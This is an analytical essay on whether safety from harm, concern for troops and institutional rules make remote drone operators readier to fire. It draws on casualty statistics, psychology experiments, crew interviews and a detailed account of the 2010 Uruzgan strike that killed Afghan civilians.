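Some writers have argued that safety leads to better decisions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks armed robots could behave better than human soldiers, partly because they need no drive for self-preservation. A soldier who cannot tell whether a figure is hostile may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot could hold its fire until it was sure, and its commander could accept the risk of losing it.

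The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued mainly that armies owe it to their soldiers not to expose them to deadly risk without need. He also thought that a remote pilot, being out of danger, could take longer to check a target because her side risked losing only a machine.

Sparrow reports a similar view from other authors, who hold that drone operators are less likely to feel terror or anger and so can think more clearly about the ethics of their actions. He notes a tension between this and another common defence of drone crews, that killing troubles them deeply. Both can be true, because a pilot may be calm before a shot and distressed after it, but then her distress is not evidence that she was careful.

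Arkin and Strawser are right that safety removes the operator's own injury from M, the loss from a missed threat. If W, the loss from a wrongful engagement, stays the same, the ratio of W to M rises. The best criterion for firing rises with it, so she should fire on fewer harmless people.

But W may change too. Suppose a soldier on the ground minds both errors equally, at 4 units each, and half of what he minds about missing a threat is the chance of being hurt himself. Moving him to a console removes that chance, so M falls to 2 and W/M rises from 1 to 2. But if strangers on a screen seem only half as real to him as strangers on a road, W also falls to 2, the ratio returns to 1, and he is as ready to fire as he was on the ground, even though he is now safe.

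The evidence on whether distance numbs crews in this way is mixed. Sparrow cites press accounts of crews who were eager to attack and whose trainers had to remind them that real people died. Other accounts he cites describe crews who struggled with what they did. Jeangène Vilmer doubts that distance makes killing easier. He points out that many of the worst massacres of recent decades happened at close range, and that drone crews see far more of the people they kill than most jet pilots do, because they stay to count the dead. He also cites studies in which drone crews had mental health problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft. But Sparrow says people can be traumatised by acts that gave them no moral qualms at the time.

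The Patriot shootdown is a particular problem for Arkin's argument. The Patriot's computer had no instinct for self-preservation, but it classified a friendly aircraft as a missile because people had given it broad criteria. A machine without fear can still have a low criterion if its designers are worried enough about missing a threat. Arkin could answer that they should design it to wait longer before firing. That would work for a robot whose loss matters little, but the Patriot was protecting people, and waiting would have put them at risk. Strawser's patient pilot faces the same problem whenever soldiers on the ground depend on her.

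Crews that have time to check a target do not necessarily use it well, either. Sarah Holewinski, who directed the Center for Civilians in Conflict, and the military analyst Larry Lewis wrote that drones can help avoid civilian casualties "if used with that intent in mind". Lewis had already studied the results of American drone use in Afghanistan.

### Ten times likelier, but per engagement

Lewis's study for the US military compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. The study is classified except for a summary, and *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (Geographical Imaginations, 2013) reproduces the summary's opening paragraph. Drone strikes caused about as many civilian casualties per incident as crewed aircraft, but were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause them per engagement. The Guardian reported this as ten times more civilian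 casualties, which is a claim about their number rather than their likelihood per engagement.

The difference lies in what counts as an incident. Derek Gregory, the geographer who writes the blog Geographical Imaginations, could not get the Pentagon to explain the terms, but Lewis explained them. According to Gregory's post *Playing a blinder*, Lewis used "engagement" to mean any use of force against a target and "incident" to mean an engagement that harmed civilians. So drones were about ten times as likely to harm civilians each time they attacked, but the average number of civilian casualties per incident was similar for both kinds of aircraft.

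This can leave drones with the smaller total. According to Gregory, they accounted for about 5 or 6% of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan during the period. Suppose, for illustration, that they also carried out 5% of the engagements.

| | Drones | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 100 | 1,900 |
| Share that harmed civilians | 10% | 1% |
| Civilian casualty incidents | 10 | 19 |
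| Casualties per incident | 4 | 4 |
| Total civilian casualties | 40 | 76 |

In this example, crewed aircraft cause nearly twice as many casualties, but a drone attack is ten times as likely to cause them. The rate per engagement better measures the risk of a single attack. Lewis cautioned that the figure came from one country and one period and might not recur, but he expected the risk factors he had found in the incidents to persist unless someone addressed them.

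Those factors remain classified, though the summary recommends training to address them. Holewinski and Lewis did name one, the limited training that drone operators and analysts had received in how to minimise civilian harm. More training would have taken time away from operations when commanders wanted more drones and more flights. If limited training accounts for much of the gap, the crews' safety did not cause the gap or make up for the missing training. The published material does not show how much of the gap it explains.

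Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, trace most civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. Troops and aircrews mistook farmers digging ditches for men burying bombs, and farm tools for weapons. They also assumed that people near fighters were fighters themselves. Better training might raise crews' sensitivity, their criterion or both.

### What the comparison cannot show

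A civilian casualty incident differs from a wrongful engagement. A bomb that kills a real fighter and wounds a passer-by causes an incident even though the crew identified their target correctly. If a crew kill a farmer and everyone continues to believe he was a fighter, no incident is recorded. After airstrikes in Deh Bala in July 2008, an American spokesman denied that civilians had died, but an inquiry later confirmed dozens of civilian casualties in a group walking to a wedding. Drone crews often stay overhead to assess the damage, while jets tend to leave, so harm done by drones might also be more likely to be discovered. That could explain part of the tenfold gap, but probably not all of it.

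No one could work out the crews' criterion from Lewis's figure either, because it leaves out the harmless people they considered attacking and spared. The figure also depends on how common threats are among the people a crew considers. Suppose two crews each have a d′ of 2 and a criterion of zero, so that both fire at about 84% of threats and 16% of harmless people. If 95% of the people the first crew considers are threats, about 1% of its engagements will be wrongful. If only 63% of the people the second crew considers are threats, about 10% of its engagements will be wrongful, even though both crews judge equally well and are equally ready to fire.

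Something like this may have happened in Afghanistan. According to Jeangène Vilmer, a jet pilot usually bombs a target that other people have chosen, while a drone crew searches an area, decides who looks suspicious, follows him, attacks and assesses the result. Crews who do their own searching probably come across more harmless people. The two groups also overlapped, because crewed aircraft often attacked people whom a drone had been watching, as helicopters did in a 2010 strike in Uruzgan province. A drone crew's mistake could therefore lead to a strike in which a helicopter fired the weapon.

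Lewis's comparison is weak evidence about fear, mainly because he was mostly comparing remote pilots with jet crews who were also in little danger from their targets. A man with a rifle has almost no chance of hitting a fighter at altitude. Strawser himself, in a passage that Jeangène Vilmer quotes, asked how fair the fight was between an F-22 pilot and a tribal warrior with a rocket-propelled grenade. During the Kosovo war of 1999, French pilots lived near Venice, ate pizza with friends and flew off the next day to drop bombs. Such pilots could still crash or be hit by an air-defence missile, and those who flew low to use their cannon took a greater risk. Helicopter crews were in more danger still, but the published paragraph of Lewis's summary does not break down crewed aircraft by type.

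Jet crews had the lower rate, even though they were in slightly more danger. If that danger had made them much readier to fire at harmless people, we would expect their rate to be higher, unless something else outweighed the effect. This does not refute premise 1, because the two groups differed in many other ways. But it is evidence against the idea that taking a crew out of danger is enough to make wrongful strikes rare.

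The Council on Foreign Relations' *US Airstrikes Iraq and Syria Versus Drone Strikes Pakistan Yemen and Somalia* revisits an earlier finding that drone strikes outside battlefields were far less precise than crewed strikes in Iraq and Syria. The US government reported 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015, with between 64 and 116 non-combatants killed, or about 0.19 per strike at the midpoint. This comparison is even harder to use than Lewis's because the drones and crewed aircraft were fighting in different countries. The early record from Iraq and Syria was also thin. Geographical Imaginations reports that after about 1,000 strikes there, the Pentagon had looked into 18 allegations of civilian casualties and dismissed 13 as not credible.

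Civilian harm from drone strikes has varied even while their crews remained safe. CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, an earlier report by Lewis, observes that drone strikes there were more likely to cause civilian casualties than military drone strikes in Afghanistan. The rate in Pakistan also fell steeply. Using counts by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the New America Foundation, Lewis and Vavrichek calculate that 64 to 70% of strikes before 2008 killed civilians, compared with about a third in 2008 and 2009 and 13 or 14% from 2010. These counts rely on outside reporting, which could miss deaths or mistake fighters for civilians. But if the trend is even roughly right, the crews' own safety cannot explain the fall, because they were out of their targets' reach throughout.

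To isolate the effect of danger, researchers would need to compare crews with the same training, aircraft and missions but different exposure to danger. The US Air Force has flown drones from home and also sent pilots to bases in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Sahel. Comparing the same pilots' records in both places, including the targets they considered and left alone, would be a fairer test than comparing drones with jets. However, it would measure the effect of living on a base that the enemy might shell. The nearest equivalent for danger from the target itself would be to study an air-defence crew who judged some tracks aimed at their own position and others aimed at someone else's.

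## Danger to others as a substitute for danger to oneself

Premise 3 holds that nothing else in a remote supervisor's position lowers her criterion as self-threat does, but danger to the troops she is protecting might. Blair and House (2017), in *Avengers in Wrath*, describe a drone crew's situation as "kill or someone else will be killed". Blair flew gunships over Iraq before he flew Predators, and House counselled drone crews. If danger to others affects a shooter as danger to herself does, the supervisor watching the patrol beside its broken-down vehicle gains little from being in another country.

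### Alarm, duty and dread of guilt

A supervisor who says she is afraid for the patrol could mean three things. She may feel alarm, with a racing heart and tense muscles, as if she were in danger herself. She may feel a strong duty to protect the soldiers, even while her pulse stays level. Or she may dread the guilt she would have to live with in the months afterwards if she let them die. She can feel all three at once, but they may not favour the same decision.

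Alarm most resembles what the police officers felt in front of the cannon. It could lower the supervisor's criterion by making her quicker to see a weapon or press a key. It could also reduce her sensitivity if she hurries, or if she stares at the driver and never notices the melons. But the volunteers who expected random shocks made fewer wrong keypresses, so alarm might also help her hold back.

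Duty raises M, the loss from a missed threat. In the earlier example, moving a soldier to a console cut M from 4 units to 2, while W, the loss from a wrongful engagement, stayed at 4. Suppose he now spends his shifts listening to the patrol on the radio and comes to care enough about their injuries to bring M back up to 4. If threats and harmless vehicles are equally common and his d′ is 2, then under the best criterion he would fire on about 16% of harmless vehicles, up from 9%, even though he is calm and safe and sees as well as before.

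A sense of duty can also favour restraint. Someone who feels responsible for the farmers on the road as well as the soldiers has a higher W. Duty is unlikely to impair her sensitivity, and may make her look more carefully.

A supervisor can dread the guilt of either error, missing a threat or shooting a civilian. Imagining dead soldiers lowers her criterion for firing, and imagining a dead child raises it. If she imagines both, she may hesitate until the countdown ends, and in a system that fires unless she vetoes it, the weapon will then fire.

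The type of control might also change what she dreads. Suppose people feel guiltier about harm they cause by acting than about harm they allow. With an approval key, she would kill the farmer by approving the shot, whereas the soldiers would die because she did nothing, so her dread would favour holding fire. With a veto, the farmer would die because she did nothing, whereas the soldiers would die after she acted to stop the shot, so the same dread would favour letting the weapon fire. This is conjecture, and none of the research below tests it.

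### Reflexes and rescues in the laboratory

An electrical pulse to the hand makes people blink, and they blink harder when the hand is near the face, because whatever is hurting the hand might also hurt the eyes. Fossataro, Sambo and colleagues (2016) used this reflex to study how people respond to danger to others in *Interpersonal interactions and empathy modulate perception of threat and defensive responses*.

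In the first experiment, participants' own faces were still at risk. Twenty volunteers blinked 93% more strongly, on average, when their own hand was near their face than when it was far away. When they kept their own hand away and another person's hand came near their face, they blinked 41% more strongly.

The other experiments are closer to the supervisor's case, because the participant's hand, which received the pulse, was near someone else's face. Twenty new volunteers blinked 35% more strongly when the hand was near the other person's face than when it was far away, compared with 70% for their own face. But the two people faced the same way, so the hand may also have been close enough to the participant's face to seem dangerous. In a further test with 15 new volunteers, the increase was 31% when the two people faced the same way and 34% when they faced each other, compared with 55% for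 the participant's own face.

A blink cannot protect another person's eyes, so the result suggests that people react to a danger to someone else partly as if it were their own. In these experiments, that reaction was a little over half as strong as the reaction to their own danger. When the pair faced each other, people who described themselves as more concerned for others showed a larger increase. That correlation is fragile because it comes from 15 people and did not appear when the pair faced the same way.

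The blink experiments are good evidence that people can feel alarm when someone else is in danger, but weak evidence that a supervisor would. In the experiments, the other person was within arm's reach and the pulse went through the participant's own hand, whereas the supervisor sees small figures from above. A stronger blink also doesn't show that judgment is impaired, since someone could flinch at danger to the patrol and still judge the truck correctly.

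Vieira, Olsson and Shackman (2022), in *Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans*, did study decisions. They scanned 49 volunteers' brains while showing them what looked like live video of another participant awaiting one or two electric shocks. The man was working with the researchers, and the video was a recording. If a volunteer refused to help, the volunteer stayed safe and the man always received the shocks. If a volunteer helped, the man had about a 30% chance of escaping the shocks, but if he didn't escape, both received them.

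Before choosing to help, volunteers showed more activity in several regions that are active when people escape danger to themselves, but only when they had to choose several seconds before the shock. These regions included the periaqueductal gray, the midbrain region that also featured in the experiment with the Dutch police recruits. The researchers asked the volunteers afterwards how threatened they had felt and how distressed the other man had seemed. Volunteers helped more often the more closely activity in their left amygdala and left insula matched their own sense of threat, but activity that matched the other man's distress did not predict helping.

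Everyone who helped risked a shock to the ankle, so some or all of this brain activity may have reflected fear for themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that fear for others and fear for oneself are the same in the brain, though it does show that people can help someone else while feeling such fear. To show that danger to another person is enough to cause it, the researchers would have had to let people help without risking a shock.

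The volunteers in the scanner helped no more often when the shock was close than when it was several seconds away, although 98 people in an earlier study had. Vieira and colleagues had asked the scanned volunteers to balance helping and refusing, which may have hidden a difference. They did choose about 0.17 seconds faster when the shock was close, but by then they had also had longer to decide.

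The volunteers in the scanner also risked pain themselves to spare another person, whereas a supervisor who lets a drone fire at a truck that may not be a threat puts the driver at risk. And the volunteers knew that the shock was coming, so they never had to judge whether a threat was real. The experiment therefore cannot show whether danger to another person changes either the criterion or d′.

### What crews say about the troops

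Crews care about the soldiers below. For *Distance in War*, Campo (2015) interviewed 111 American crew members from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed with a Predator or Reaper. He found that the safety of friendly ground troops produced the highest rates of emotional response, even though the crews had usually never met the soldiers. One interviewee said, "It's about supporting the ground units, not taking life."

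According to the abstract of Campo's full study, actual or near collateral damage also produced some of the highest rates. Both errors therefore upset crews, so it is hard to infer a low criterion from their attachment to the troops. If a crew minds losing a soldier and killing a farmer equally, the ratio of W to M is 1, however strongly they feel about both.

*The Distance Paradox* draws on Lee's interviews with 66 current and former British Reaper crew members and 24 spouses and partners. Almost all the crew members described surges of adrenaline and a racing heart before and during a strike. Lee sat behind one sensor operator who held his breath for the half-minute his missile took to reach an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike.

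These accounts show that people in no physical danger can have strong bodily reactions, but not that the reactions come from fear for the troops. Lee attributes them partly to the knowledge that an imprecise shot could kill civilians or allied soldiers, and notes that crews also know many people are watching them work. One former crew member said that when he sees police helicopter footage on television, his heart still speeds up and he starts planning an attack on whoever is being followed, even though there are no troops to protect.

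Campo describes an F-16 pilot who sat in on a Reaper training mission and felt his heart rate rise when friendly troops came under fire. He was safe and had no weapon to release, so his reaction may have been alarm at danger to others. But because this was a training mission, it may instead have come from years of flying similar missions himself.

Duty is easier to find in the interviews. Lee found that crews often saw themselves as protectors, both of troops and of the people living under Islamic State. One man, whom Lee calls Ross, said the strikes that trouble him are the ones that do not happen, perhaps because civilians are nearby, and the crew has to leave behind someone who may go on to kill. In such cases, holding fire is unpleasant even before anyone has come to harm, which could tempt a crew to fire.

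The loss of soldiers can trouble crews for years. Johnny, a British pilot, was watching over a convoy when one of its vehicles drove through a large puddle at a junction and exploded. Neither his crew nor the soldiers' hand-held detectors had found the bomb under the water. He said that the feeling of impotence never left them. This sounds like guilt or grief over a threat that nobody could have seen. A crew that remembers such a loss might become quicker to see bombs at other junctions, but Lee did not compare anyone's decisions before and after one.

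Wrongful deaths also haunt crew members. Jamie, who coordinated intelligence for a Reaper crew, had served on the ground in Afghanistan and joined to protect soldiers like those he had known. His first strike hit a Taliban vehicle carrying explosives and killed several civilians, and he watched for hours as people removed the bodies. After a strike like that, a supervisor may dread firing on the next vehicle, whereas one with Johnny's memories may dread missing the next bomb. Many crews will have both kinds of memory.

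### From feelings to decisions

A few of the interviews describe what crews did as well as what they felt. Jevglevskaja and Galliott's *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* retells one of Lee's cases, in which an armed man came out of a compound that Taliban fighters had been shooting from for days. Friendly troops were approaching, and the Reaper pilot had every approval he needed to fire. He refused because he thought the man was probably a farmer, even as the controller on the ground scolded him for putting the troops at risk.

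That pilot had strong reasons to fear for the soldiers and still held his fire. His case shows that danger to others does not always make crews shoot. It does not show how often such danger does lead them to shoot, because a pilot who fired out of that fear in the same situation and killed a farmer might never have learned of his mistake, or might not have volunteered the story.

The 22 strikes that Campo's interviewees stopped or delayed have the same limitation, and the two accounts of them differ slightly. According to his article, each crew had been directed to strike, whereas C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015) reports that the crews had authorization to fire and chose not to. This difference affects how much independence the cases show, because declining to use a permission takes less resolve than resisting an instruction.

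Jevglevskaja and Galliott warn against generalising from so few testimonies. They found that crew members' words supported opposite claims about distance and killing. More interviews would give a better picture of how crews feel but would not show where their criterion lies.

### Long watching and reluctance to kill

A crew that cares about people on the ground might also become too reluctant to fire. Enemark's *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* gives three reasons why drone operators might find killing hard. They run no physical risk, so they may feel they lack a soldier's usual licence to kill. They go home each day to a place where killing is a crime. And their cameras show them a target drinking tea, doing his laundry and shopping for cigarettes. Operators who kill anyway may suffer *moral injury*, the lasting shame or guilt that comes from believing they have betrayed their own standards.

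Such a person may mind killing even a real attacker. If she counts each correct engagement as a loss of K units, firing at a threat reduces her loss by only M − K, and the ratio W/M in the rule for firing becomes W/(M − K). In the example above, W and M were both 4, so a K of 2 raises the ratio from 1 to 2, and under the best criterion she again fires on 9% of harmless vehicles. Her reluctance to kill would then exactly cancel the effect of her extra concern for the patrol, though she would also miss more real threats.

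A supervisor protecting a patrol is least likely to feel this reluctance. Enemark expects it mainly in targeted killings far from any battle. When troops are under attack, operators usually have little time to watch the target beforehand, and the danger he poses makes killing him easier to justify. The supervisor's concern for the patrol, which could lower her criterion, would then be strongest when she felt the least of the reluctance that might offset it.

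Even in targeted killings, it is unclear how much watching a target for a long time matters. A British pilot told Lee about following one man for weeks, learning when he ate and how he played with his children, and then seeing the family's grief after the strike. But Campo found that crews who had tracked a target for a long time responded to the killing much like those who had not. Blair and House found that when crews knew a target had tortured or murdered captives, learning more about him made them more determined and the strike less traumatic.

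Campo's result does not rule out reluctance, because he compared only responses to strikes that took place. If watching a man for a month persuades a crew to spare him, the comparison leaves that case out. Blair and House's observation has a different weakness, which is that a crew can become surer that a man deserves to die without becoming surer that he is the man on the screen. After hearing about a killer's crimes for weeks, they may be too quick to conclude that they have found him.

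Watching a target can also change when a crew fires without changing what evidence they require. Blair and House describe a pilot, himself a father, who had already decided that a man was a legitimate target. He waited for hours until the man had walked far enough from his child for the child to survive the strike. The child then began gathering the pieces of his father's body, and the pilot asked another crew to take over.

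The clearest signs of reluctance come from people who stopped killing. Two of Lee's interviewees became unable to kill even a confirmed enemy in a lawful strike. About 4% of Campo's interviewees, or four or five people, had acted to avoid killing, and half of them hid this from their superiors. If the most reluctant people leave the work or arrange to be elsewhere, those who remain will on average be more willing to fire. Moral injury could therefore make the force as a whole less hesitant, even if it makes some individuals more hesitant.

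Clinical studies add little about either tendency. Enemark cites one in which 4.3% of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, compared with 10 to 18% of personnel returning from deployment. He points out that post-traumatic stress typically follows fear for one's own life, while moral injury comes from guilt about harm to others, so crews could have a low rate of post-traumatic stress and a high rate of moral injury. Neither rate would show how much evidence a crew requires before firing.

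The studies do point to fatigue as a risk. Campo cites a 2011 Air Force study that found emotional exhaustion in 14 to 26% of crew members, mainly because of shift work and long hours, and the partners Lee interviewed complained constantly of tiredness. Exhaustion may reduce a supervisor's sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell a farmer from a bomber, regardless of how she feels about either.

### A shooting test with only a partner at risk

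None of the shooting experiments described earlier put a teammate at risk while the shooter stayed safe. Researchers could test this by adapting the design that compares shocks with fines. A participant would decide whether to shoot armed and unarmed people on a screen, and a partner in another room would receive a shock whenever the participant failed to shoot an armed one. Researchers might avoid shocking anyone by using recorded video, as Vieira and colleagues did, as long as participants believe the partner is real.

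The experiment would also need a victim for wrongful shots, such as a stranger in a third room who appears to receive the same shock whenever the participant shoots an unarmed figure. Otherwise participants would weigh a person's pain against a mistake in a game, and even calm participants would have good reason to lean towards firing.

Further comparisons could separate alarm, duty and dread of guilt.

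| One group of participants | Another group | If people in the left-hand group are readier to fire, a likely cause is |
|---|---|---|
| The partner receives shocks at random | Nobody receives shocks | Alarm, since firing cannot protect the partner |
| The partner is a teammate | The partner is a stranger | Duty towards one's own side |
| They expect to meet the partner afterwards | They expect never to meet the partner | Dread of guilt, or of embarrassment |

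In the second and third comparisons, the shocks would follow errors as described above. The researchers would monitor heart rate and startle responses throughout. If teammates made participants more ready to fire without raising their heart rates, duty would explain the change better than alarm would.

Each participant would need many trials, and each group would need dozens of participants, to reveal a difference of a few percentage points, because someone who fires at 16% of unarmed figures in the long run could easily fire at anywhere from 9 to 23 out of 100.

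Half the participants should have to approve each shot, and the other half should be able to veto it. If people fear guilt for what they do more than for what they fail to do, expecting to meet the partner should make those with a veto more willing to let the weapon fire, and should have less effect on those who approve each shot.

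## How force protection enters a remote decision

Even if a supervisor felt nothing for the patrol beside its broken-down vehicle, she would still work under rules that exist partly to protect the patrol. She would hear about the danger from a soldier who was in it, and an officer on the ground might have the authority to tell her to fire. *Force protection*, the duty and practice of keeping one's own troops from harm, can therefore favour firing even if she stays calm. Premise 3, that nothing else in her position has the same effect as self-threat, could be false because of the institution she works in.

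### From the patrol to the console

If gunmen attack the patrol, its commander reports *troops in contact*, the military term for ground troops exchanging fire with an enemy, and aircraft come to help. In Afghanistan in 2010, they took about eight to ten minutes to arrive on average, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, part of Derek Gregory's study of one airstrike. Aircrews did not first check that the troops were under fire, and an American air force general explained that this was not their business.

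A *joint terminal attack controller*, a service member qualified to direct airstrikes, tells the crew by radio what the ground commander wants, where the troops are and what to attack. The controller is often with the troops, so much of what a distant supervisor knows about the threat may come from someone who is in danger from it.

The rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force, determine what she may do with this information. Human Rights Watch's *Airstrikes*, a chapter of a 2008 report, compares the rules for defensive airstrikes in Afghanistan. Both NATO and the United States required "hostile intent", which NATO defined as "manifest and overwhelming force" and the United States as "the threat of the imminent use of force". A senior American general added that imminent did not have to mean instantaneous. American troops could therefore call for a strike on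 people who had not yet attacked anyone. Another American commander defended this as necessary flexibility, and said the NATO definition was ineffective because every country applied its own standard.

The broader American definition permits firing on weaker evidence and makes the judgement harder. Gunfire is fairly easy to recognise, but crews have to guess intent from a route, a pause or a flash of headlights, and farmers and fighters look much more alike in these respects. A crew applying the American definition may therefore have a lower criterion and a lower d′ than a crew waiting for someone to shoot.

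A report of troops in contact also gives even a calm supervisor reason to decide on less evidence, because soldiers may die while she checks.

Declaring "troops in contact" can have some of these effects even when no troops are in danger. In September 2009, a German commander at Kunduz wanted to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. He declared troops in contact, which allowed him to treat the strike as self-defence, although his garrison was 10 km away and no other coalition troops were nearby. The American F-15 pilots saw crowds around the tankers and proposed a show of force to scatter them. He overruled the pilots, and the strike killed at least 60 civilians and possibly more than 140.

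### Planned strikes and rescues

For its 2008 report *Troops in Contact*, Human Rights Watch built a database of every reported airstrike in Afghanistan from November 2005 to July 2008. It took its data on strikes from the US Air Force's daily summaries and its data on deaths from aid groups, the United Nations, the Afghan human rights commission, hospitals and the press.

| Period | Airstrikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
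|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 | 116 |
| 2007 | 22 | 321 |
| January to July 2008 | 12 | at least 119 |

Almost all of these civilian deaths came in unplanned strikes, mostly in support of ground troops whom insurgents had attacked. Human Rights Watch found only one planned strike that killed civilians in 2006 and one in 2007, and was unsure about both, because the first may not have been planned and the second may have been a rocket attack from the ground.

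At most two of the 47 deadly strikes, or about 4%, were planned. Working out the risk of a single planned or unplanned strike would also require knowing how many of each kind harmed nobody. Planned strikes were far safer if they made up a quarter of all strikes, but about as dangerous as the rest if they made up only 4%.

If planned strikes were safer, more time and better information could be the reason, rather than concern for the troops. Before a planned strike, staff watched the area for hours or days, estimated the likely harm to civilians and gathered detailed intelligence. The pilot also had to identify the target by eye and could call off the attack. When troops were in contact, the controller's own estimate of the harm was one of the few checks, and he often made it under fire. Many of these battles began because the troops had poor intelligence about where the insurgents were. The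 extra time and information in planned strikes would raise sensitivity and reduce civilian deaths even if everyone's criterion stayed the same.

A better comparison would be between hurried strikes to rescue troops and hurried strikes on fleeting targets when no troops are in danger. Human Rights Watch describes cases of both but does not give separate rates. The aircraft that hit the wedding party at Deh Bala, killing 47 people, were attacking a "target of opportunity", and other strikes hit insurgents who had retreated into villages. Haste and poor information can evidently lead to civilian deaths even when no troops need rescuing.

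The sample also says little about remote crews in particular, because drones released so few of the weapons.

Changes in the rules are somewhat better evidence that institutions matter. In July 2007, NATO and the United States announced that they would use smaller bombs and delay attacks that might harm civilians. Airstrikes killed 49 civilians in the last five months of that year, compared with 272 in the first seven, although the tonnage of bombs rose. In July 2009, General McChrystal ordered commanders to limit airstrikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. Deaths from airstrikes fell by more than a third over the next twelve months, according to a study that Gregory cites. Neither change made aircrews safer. But the fighting also changed over these periods, and civilian deaths rose again in 2008, so the rules may explain only part of these declines.

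### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

There is an unusually full record of how a remote crew learned of danger to troops before a strike in Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010. Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the military command in Afghanistan, and the Pentagon later released more than 2,000 pages of papers from his investigation. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the official record of the crew's conversations in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*.

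At about three in the morning, helicopters landed a twelve-man American Special Forces team and some fifty Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod. They had come to find a bomb factory but could not start searching until 6:15, so they waited in the dark. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) recounts that insurgents had ambushed the team on an earlier mission as it left its helicopters, wounding five men. The controller was on his last mission before going home, and he later told investigators that he had been very anxious. The team was intercepting Taliban radio messages calling for reinforcements. At 4:45 the ground commander reported that two groups of fighters meant to surround him.

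Nine minutes later, a gunship overhead found three vehicles five or six kilometres to the north, carrying more than thirty villagers. They included students, shopkeepers, men hoping for work in Iran and families with children, and they were travelling together because they feared the Taliban. The controller immediately said, "those vehicles are bad", and spoke of trying to get enough evidence to attack. By 5:03 he was fairly sure that the rules on hostile intent allowed a strike. The gunship's sensors showed only hot spots, so its commander asked the crew of a Predator drone to look at the vehicles.

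The Predator's pilot, camera operator and intelligence coordinator were at Creech Air Force Base, near Las Vegas. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages. The Predator pilot told his crew "So it's us" after the gunship ran low on fuel and left at 5:34.

Over the next few minutes the screeners reported a possible weapon, then a child, then a second child. The crew accepted the report of a weapon but argued about the reports of children. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot told the controller about a "possible rifle" and "two possible children", although the screeners had not called the children "possible" in their messages, as a member of the intelligence staff later read them out. The crew also thought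 they had seen someone thrown into a truck, so the pilot reported the potential use of human shields without consulting the screeners.

Ordinary behaviour began to look sinister to the crew. When they could not see weapons on the passengers, the pilot said local men hid them under their clothes. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, the camera operator said this was what the Taliban did.

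The ground commander had meanwhile asked for helicopters using the term "AirTIC", an informal label for aircraft wanted as a precaution in case fighting began. By the time his request reached the helicopter base, it had turned into a standard report of troops in contact, meaning troops already in a fight. The lead pilot believed the team was about to be overrun. As the helicopters set off, the lieutenant in command radioed that the convoy had heavy weapons, though nobody watching the convoy had seen any.

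At about 6:50, two F-15 jets that the commander had not wanted flew overhead, and the convoy turned west, away from Khod. The controller wondered whether it was fleeing or trying to outflank his team, and the Predator pilot replied that he couldn't tell. At 7:10 the chief screener wrote that the vehicles seemed to be "evading the area", and then that they were too far from the troops to be outflanking them. The pilot never passed this on. He later told investigators that assuming a flanking movement was "the most conservative call", because it meant "keeping our guys on the ground safe". One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, had taken "conservative" to mean not firing.

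Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer at the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar, watched the video shortly after eight and saw no hostile act or intent. The staff there agreed to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles, but nobody told the ground commander. He had heard new intercepts about fighters joining up, and reports that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an attack. He concluded that the convoy was about to complete a trap round his men.

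The helicopters, small armed Kiowa scouts with pilots aboard, received clearance to attack at 8:43. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* reports that a Kiowa fired missiles and rockets at the vehicles and stopped when its crew saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. The Predator did not fire. Up to 23 people died and 12 were wounded, all of them civilians. By one investigator's measurement, the convoy was about 15 km from Khod at the time of the attack, nearly three times as far as when the gunship had found it.

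### Why the convoy looked like an attack

The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), blames inaccurate reporting by the Predator crew and poor analysis by the command posts. It says that the crew ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, but does not explain why.

The pilot said he was protecting the troops. He said this after he knew that civilians had died, when it would have been embarrassing to admit that he had simply wanted a strike. Still, the explanation fits his decision not to pass on the screener's message. Soldiers might die if he wrongly reported that the convoy was leaving, whereas he may have thought that wrongly reporting a possible attack would only keep them alert. He therefore had a reason to demand more evidence before reporting a retreat than before reporting an attack. But a false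 report of an attack could also get people killed, because the man who received it could order a strike.

The crew's private talk sounds more eager than afraid. The pilot hoped the passengers would drown while fording a river. The camera operator called the convoy a "sweet" target, and the two men discussed how to go after survivors. One of McHale's investigators counted 19 passages where the crew seemed inclined to confirm a target and 13 where they altered what the screeners said. McHale blamed a "Top Gun" mentality at Creech, after a senior pilot there told him that everyone wanted to use weapons against the enemy.

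The US Air Force's own inquiry accepted that faulty communications had made the situation less clear but rejected the charge of an improper bias towards using force. The crew's commanding officer argued that the controller had wanted a strike from the start and that the crew had kept its grumbling off the radio. He was right about the controller but only partly right about the radio, because the pilot did report two children over it as two possible children. The Air Force also had an interest in clearing its own crew. McHale, an Army general, had less reason to spare the airmen, though he also recommended disciplining six Army officers.

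Eagerness and concern for the troops should have led to different reactions when the convoy turned away. A crew that only wanted the soldiers to be safe would have been relieved. This crew kept looking for roads that led back to Khod, and Gregory thinks they wanted the vehicles to take one. But a force trying to outflank the team might also turn away at first, so the crew could have just been watching for a threat.

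The crew's expectations explain much of their behaviour without either motive. The controller had called the vehicles bad before the crew began watching them. The intercepts described an attack from two directions, and Afghan soldiers at Khod said that people who drove down from there at night with their lights on were coming to reinforce the Taliban. Anyone who believed all this had good reason to expect an attack, and someone who expects an attack should fire on weaker evidence.

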